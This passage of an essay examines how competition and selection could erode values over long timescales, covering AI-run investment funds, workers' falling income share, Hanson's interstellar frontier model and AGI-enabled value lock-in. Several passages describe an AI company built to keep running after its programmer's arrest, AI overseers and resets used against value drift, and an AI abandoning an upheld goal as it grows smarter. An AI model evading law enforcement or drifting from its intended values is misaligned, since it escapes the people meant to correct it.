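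That last step assumes that their share stays small. In the robot example, capital can grow by 50% a year, or by 25% if human owners spend half of the surplus. A mathematics fund that kept putting off its research and reinvested everything would grow by the full 50%, and would go from 0.1% of all capital to half in about 38 years. Selection therefore favours owners who never spend anything, which may be easier for a program than for a person. American law requires private charitable foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but a rule that mild would hardly slow a fund growing this fast.

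Alexander worried more about control. Companies already look for loopholes in government rules, and a superintelligent company would find more. He also imagined a ride-sharing program that took payment in cryptocurrency and offered a reward to anyone who ran it, so the company would carry on even if the police arrested the programmer. More hopefully, he suggested that such companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, though he wasn't sure it would cover humans. He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world before anyone could build an entire economy around it.

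### The figures for 2026

American workers' share of income is at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year that workers' share has been below half since records began in 1929.

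Most of the decline happened before today's AI existed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites a different official measure, which fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but we can't tell how much from the total.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows by 5% while the workers' share falls from 51% to 49.6%, their total pay rises by about 2%. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, adds that the rest of the income doesn't all go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest payments together grew by only 52%. Profits that companies kept grew by 168%. Long sees those profits as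 useful investment, and they may be, but they still belong to the shareholders and tend to make their shares more valuable. Who owns those shares matters a great deal to people who may one day have to live on capital, and the workers' share of income doesn't show that.

Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). A company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has automated most of its work, so the figure is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has taken over.

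In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This suggests many companies haven't yet found a way to make much money from AI. But profits are a poor measure of how many workers AI displaces. If every law firm replaced half its staff with AI at the same low price, competition could force the firms to pass the savings on to clients, and they might report no extra profit.

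## Whether values can be held fixed over the very long run

Over millions of years even a tiny advantage can compound, so selection too weak to notice over a century could still determine who eventually exists. Hanson (1998) gave the best-known argument that it will in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He argued that once a civilisation has been spreading from star to star for a very long time, the colonists at its frontier would care mainly about whatever keeps them at the frontier.

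### Seeds, oases and the frontier

In Hanson's model, useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing between them. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds towards oases further out. Most seeds fail on the way because something inside them breaks or they hit dust. A seed that finds its oasis already occupied is too weak to try another. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how fast and far to send them, and how well to protect them.

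Which colonists stay at the frontier depends on when they launch their seeds, how many they launch and how fast they send them. Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and ten of them found new colonies. A colony could launch fewer seeds earlier, or send them faster and lose more of them, and still have a successor. Its descendants would then be ahead of everyone else's. This can continue until no colony can go faster without dying out, so at a stable frontier only one seed per colony survives on average.

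A slight difference in speed is enough to separate two lineages, for example if one averages 50% of the speed of light, including stops, and the other is 1% slower.

| Distance from the start | How far behind the slower lineage is | How much later it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 0.1 light-years | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 10 light-years | 20 years |
| 100,000 light-years | 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years |

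The difference hardly matters after 10 light-years, but by the far side of the galaxy, the faster lineage has had 2,000 years to settle at every star before the slower one arrives. The slower colonists have run out of unclaimed stars, even though nobody has attacked them.

Hanson also calculated how much colonists at the front would give up for protection. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it raises the chance of failure-free travel to its square root. A seed with a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving would then have a one-in-a-million chance, so a million tougher seeds would produce as many expected arrivals as a trillion plain ones. Colonists who fell behind would devote much of their resources to any chance to catch up. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

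The argument assumes that nobody can own an oasis before landing on it, because such a claim would be very hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in their values, act independently and have been competing for a long time. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson added the assumptions that everyone has nearly the same technology and that settled oases can defend themselves with few resources. He estimated at least a 5% chance that these assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

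The assumption about technology matters because better ships could let people from the centre overtake the frontier and punish anyone who broke the rules. Catching up becomes much harder once growth and invention near Earth slow down. A singleton that wanted to prevent the race would therefore have to control the first fast colonists before they left.

### Life behind the frontier

Most of settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier, and Hanson conceded in 2008 that people left there could have almost any values. Colonists might leave a few people at an oasis when most of the seeds depart, and those people could develop it, defend it and repopulate the neighbouring oases. Their values could vary so widely because competition selects only weakly against leaving them there.

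The strength of selection against supporting people who stay behind depends on the share of resources it takes. Suppose the frontier crosses the galaxy in 1,000 stops, and one lineage uses 1% of its launch resources at each stop to support people who stay. It will have only 0.004% as many descendants at the front as an otherwise identical lineage that uses none. If it uses a millionth of its launch resources instead, it will have 99.9% as many. A millionth of the solar system's mass is about a third of the Earth's mass, which ought to be enough for a small group to start with.

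After the fastest colonists have moved on, the people who remain may therefore care about something other than speed. They would have only the resources that the first colonists had not used up. Even so, this prediction is much less bleak than the 1998 one, although it comes from nearly the same model.

### A patient civilisation

In 2012, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do almost exactly as well by copying the Locusts' strategy first and creating the happy lives later.

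The Eudaimonians' probes would need vast amounts of data on navigation and engineering anyway. Instructions about what to do at the end might add a billionth to that data. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, they might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, about 20 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune, and random delays along the way would matter far more.

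These numbers are guesses, and the argument works only if the penalty is very small. If the penalty were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would arrive 10,000 light-years behind the Locusts, who could take many of the best stars in each distant galaxy first.

The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, and those beyond some billions of light-years are already out of reach. The Eudaimonians can stop racing once there is little left to claim. If unclaimed space went on forever, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would be fatal to them, because the Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to surround them. The ability to stop partly answers Bostrom's fear that minds with worthwhile interests might survive only by suppressing them permanently.

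Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work for a civilisation that controlled a large share of the early frontier, but said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another reader answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. A third worried that the Eudaimonians might have to devote all their resources to defence once they stopped expanding. Shulman replied that interstellar distances would make attacks difficult, and that a threatened colony could at least use its resources quickly.

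Patience works best for values about how resources are eventually used, and badly for values that restrict how to get them. A civilisation that refuses to dismantle planets with life on them, or to use machines that suffer, is at a disadvantage at every stop and can't postpone that disadvantage. If some essential technology required suffering machines, refusing could make it lose the race entirely. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for a love of art than for a rule against cruelty.

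### Copying without errors

The patient strategy requires a probe to keep its instructions intact for billions of years. Living things couldn't do this, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. Encrypting the blueprints for nanodevices makes errors fatal instead of repairing them.

Suppose a computer stores three copies of a file in separate places, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of flipping between checks. At each check, the computer takes the majority value for every bit and corrects the odd one out. The result is wrong only if at least two copies of the same bit have flipped:

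chance of a wrong bit = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

Two extra copies cut the error rate by a further factor of about 300,000. The table shows the effect on a file of a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) that a computer checks once a year for a billion years.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong bit at each check | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 billion |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000 |
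| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.035 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0000001 |

Seven copies would probably keep the file perfect for a billion years, and more efficient codes need less storage. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. A meteorite that hits a building may destroy every copy in it, so the copies have to be far apart. Someone also has to keep replacing the hardware.

A civilisation would need error correction only for the files that define its values, so the extra storage would be very small. But error correction would preserve the Locusts' values just as well, so it can't stop selection between the civilisation and the Locusts if both exist from the start.

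### Institutions that last a trillion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Lock-in here means that a set of values, once established, persists indefinitely. They leave open whether anyone will lock in values this way.

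Writing already lets the dead influence the living, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored mind, whether an upload or an AI, could answer questions that nobody had thought of when its makers stored it.

A mind that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values. Proponents of substrate-needs convergence object that this leaves no fixed original to restore. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could store the original mind unchanged. When a difficult case comes up, it could start fresh copies and tell them only what they need to know. It could also give the copies the facts in different orders and investigate any differences in their conclusions. The institution could often reset the copies that do everyday work to a tested state, or put them under supervisors that have learned less and so have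 had less chance to drift. An institution worried enough about changes to its values could avoid arguments that might cause them, even if that meant giving up philosophy.

They also argue that the usual causes of instability in human governments need not apply. Regimes have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion. AI staff need not age, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of loyal AIs wouldn't join a coup. They cite an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing, so death may matter less than people assume. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

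All this depends on first giving AI systems the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race. Its AIs would need to be only about as capable as people, and it could run slow and expensive checks because it could stop others from using less careful designs.

A colony on Hanson's frontier would have to compete with others. It could easily store seven copies of a file, but supervising every mind would take far more resources. If each worker needed its own supervisor, labour would cost twice as much, and rivals that skipped the supervision would pull ahead. The case for lock-in is therefore much stronger for an institution without competitors than for one with many.

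### What error correction cannot prevent

Error correction doesn't stop the owner of a file from changing it on purpose. A civilisation might revise its values because it has found a better argument, or because it is losing to competitors and wants to drop the values that slow it down. *Until the stars burn out* points out that an AI may maintain some state of the world only as a means to another goal. As the AI gets smarter, it may find a better means and choose to end that state. The essay compares this to factory farming, which people might abandon because technology makes it unnecessary or because they decide it is wrong.

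Even a lock-in that someone eventually ends could last an extremely long time. If the chance of ending it were one in 100 billion each year, it would last 100 billion years on average, about seven times the present age of the universe.

An institution can also change what it does without altering its instructions. Suppose the founders require all major decisions to be democratic, and citizens later learn to copy themselves. One colony gives every copy a vote, while another gives each original person one vote to share with their copies. Both can claim to follow the same text, though their politics will soon have little in common.

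Selection can act on such differences. If colonies that count every copy grow faster, their reading of the rule will spread, and checking the stored text for errors won't reveal the change. Colonies could consult the founders' stored minds, but this would help only those close enough to wait for an answer. A colony 50,000 light-years from home would wait 100,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that colonies carry a procedure for settling differences in how they pursue their goals, but colonies could come to disagree about the procedure too.

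The remaining danger is a rival from outside, which even a world government on Earth could not prevent. An alien civilisation might be more powerful than ours at first contact, and its values would have developed separately from ours. How soon we might meet one depends on how often expanding civilisations arise, how fast they spread and when they began to appear. These are the main parameters of a model by David Kipping described in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Ours is the only civilisation we know of, so nobody can say with much confidence how often expanding ones arise.

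### Selection between civilisations

Jim Buhler has generalised Hanson's argument as the "grabby values selection thesis", which holds that, other things being equal, values that encourage expansion more should be more common among the civilisations that end up controlling the most resources. Buhler considers this trivially true but is very unsure how strong the effect is.

Buhler distinguishes selection among groups within one civilisation from selection between civilisations. Locking in values early would stop only the first kind, but without lock-in Buhler expects it to be much stronger than the second. That seems right, because civilisations that arise independently on different planets don't inherit values from one another, so selection between them can only filter the ones that happen to appear.

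Speed could still affect that sorting. Hanson noted that a wave of colonists moving at 79% of another's speed would reach only about half the volume, because volume grows as the cube of distance. The expansion of the universe widens this gap. According to *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, probes could reach 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99%. The slower civilisation would reach 18% as many galaxies, compared with 53% if the universe were not expanding. A finite reachable universe therefore limits how long a small handicap can compound, but it increases the loss from a large handicap in speed.

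Values might have little effect on how fast a civilisation expands, though. If every advanced civilisation discovers the same practical speed limit, a mildly ambitious one could expand almost as fast as a fanatical one. The more important difference would then be between civilisations that expand and those that do not.

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, accept that selection would favour civilisations that expand fast and last long, if any exist. But they doubt a stronger hypothesis, proposed by Hanson and three colleagues in 2021, in which "grabby" civilisations also transform the regions they control in ways visible from far away and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The hypothesis implies that grabby civilisations will soon, by cosmic standards, control every galaxy, and that our descendants would most likely meet one 200 million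 to 2 billion years from now.

Hanson and his colleagues' main evidence is that humanity seems to have appeared early. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so one might expect most civilisations to arise much later than ours. But if grabby civilisations soon fill all the available space, no new ones can arise after that, and our early appearance is no longer surprising.

Friederich and Wenmackers answer that the same kind of reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. In a universe full of grabby civilisations, most observers would belong to one and live long after us. We are early and don't belong to one, which would count against the hypothesis. The result depends on what people assume they know about their own place before considering the evidence, and no choice is obviously correct.

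Friederich and Wenmackers also give reasons to think the hypothesis unlikely from the start. Intelligent life may be so rare that civilisations never meet, travel between galaxies may be impossible, or advanced civilisations may always destroy themselves. But they acknowledge that such obstacles have to stop practically every civilisation, because if enough get past them, those few will dominate.

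Their most interesting objection is that selection might favour restraint, so the values best suited to expansion need not be the greediest. A civilisation that visibly takes its surroundings apart shows others its resources and may look like a threat. One that expands quietly and leaves room for others might avoid wars and keep expanding through regions that others already occupy. This is speculative, as they admit, and a quiet civilisation could still lose to a ruthless one.

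### The cost of a value and the number of rounds

Hanson and Shulman agree about most of the mechanism. They differ mainly on how much a value slows its holders' growth and how many rounds of competition there will be. If a value reduces growth by a fraction c in each round, after n rounds its holders have (1 − c)ⁿ times as many descendants as an otherwise identical lineage without it.

| Cost per round | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
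|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| One in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

A value is fairly safe if the competitive disadvantage it creates in each round, multiplied by the number of rounds, is well below one. If the product is well above one, the value is at serious risk of disappearing. The same value can therefore survive in some futures but not others.

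The number of rounds depends partly on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Hanson assumed in 2008 that no seed could reliably and rapidly cover a million light-years in a single voyage. Under that limit, crossing 10 billion light-years would take at least 10,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a value that reduced its holders' descendants by 0.01% per round would leave them with 37% as many as rivals without it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spread across many stars could fairly easily launch the colonisation of the entire reachable universe. If it sent probes directly to every galaxy, spreading between galaxies would take only one round, and the same value would reduce its holders' descendants by only 0.01% at that stage.

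A probe can preserve only the values that its builders still have when they launch it, and most of the rounds of copying might take place before anyone launches one. Uploads or AI agents that copied themselves once a week would go through 52,000 rounds in 1,000 years. If holding a value meant making 0.01% fewer copies per round than rivals did, its holders would end up with about 0.6% as many descendants as those rivals.
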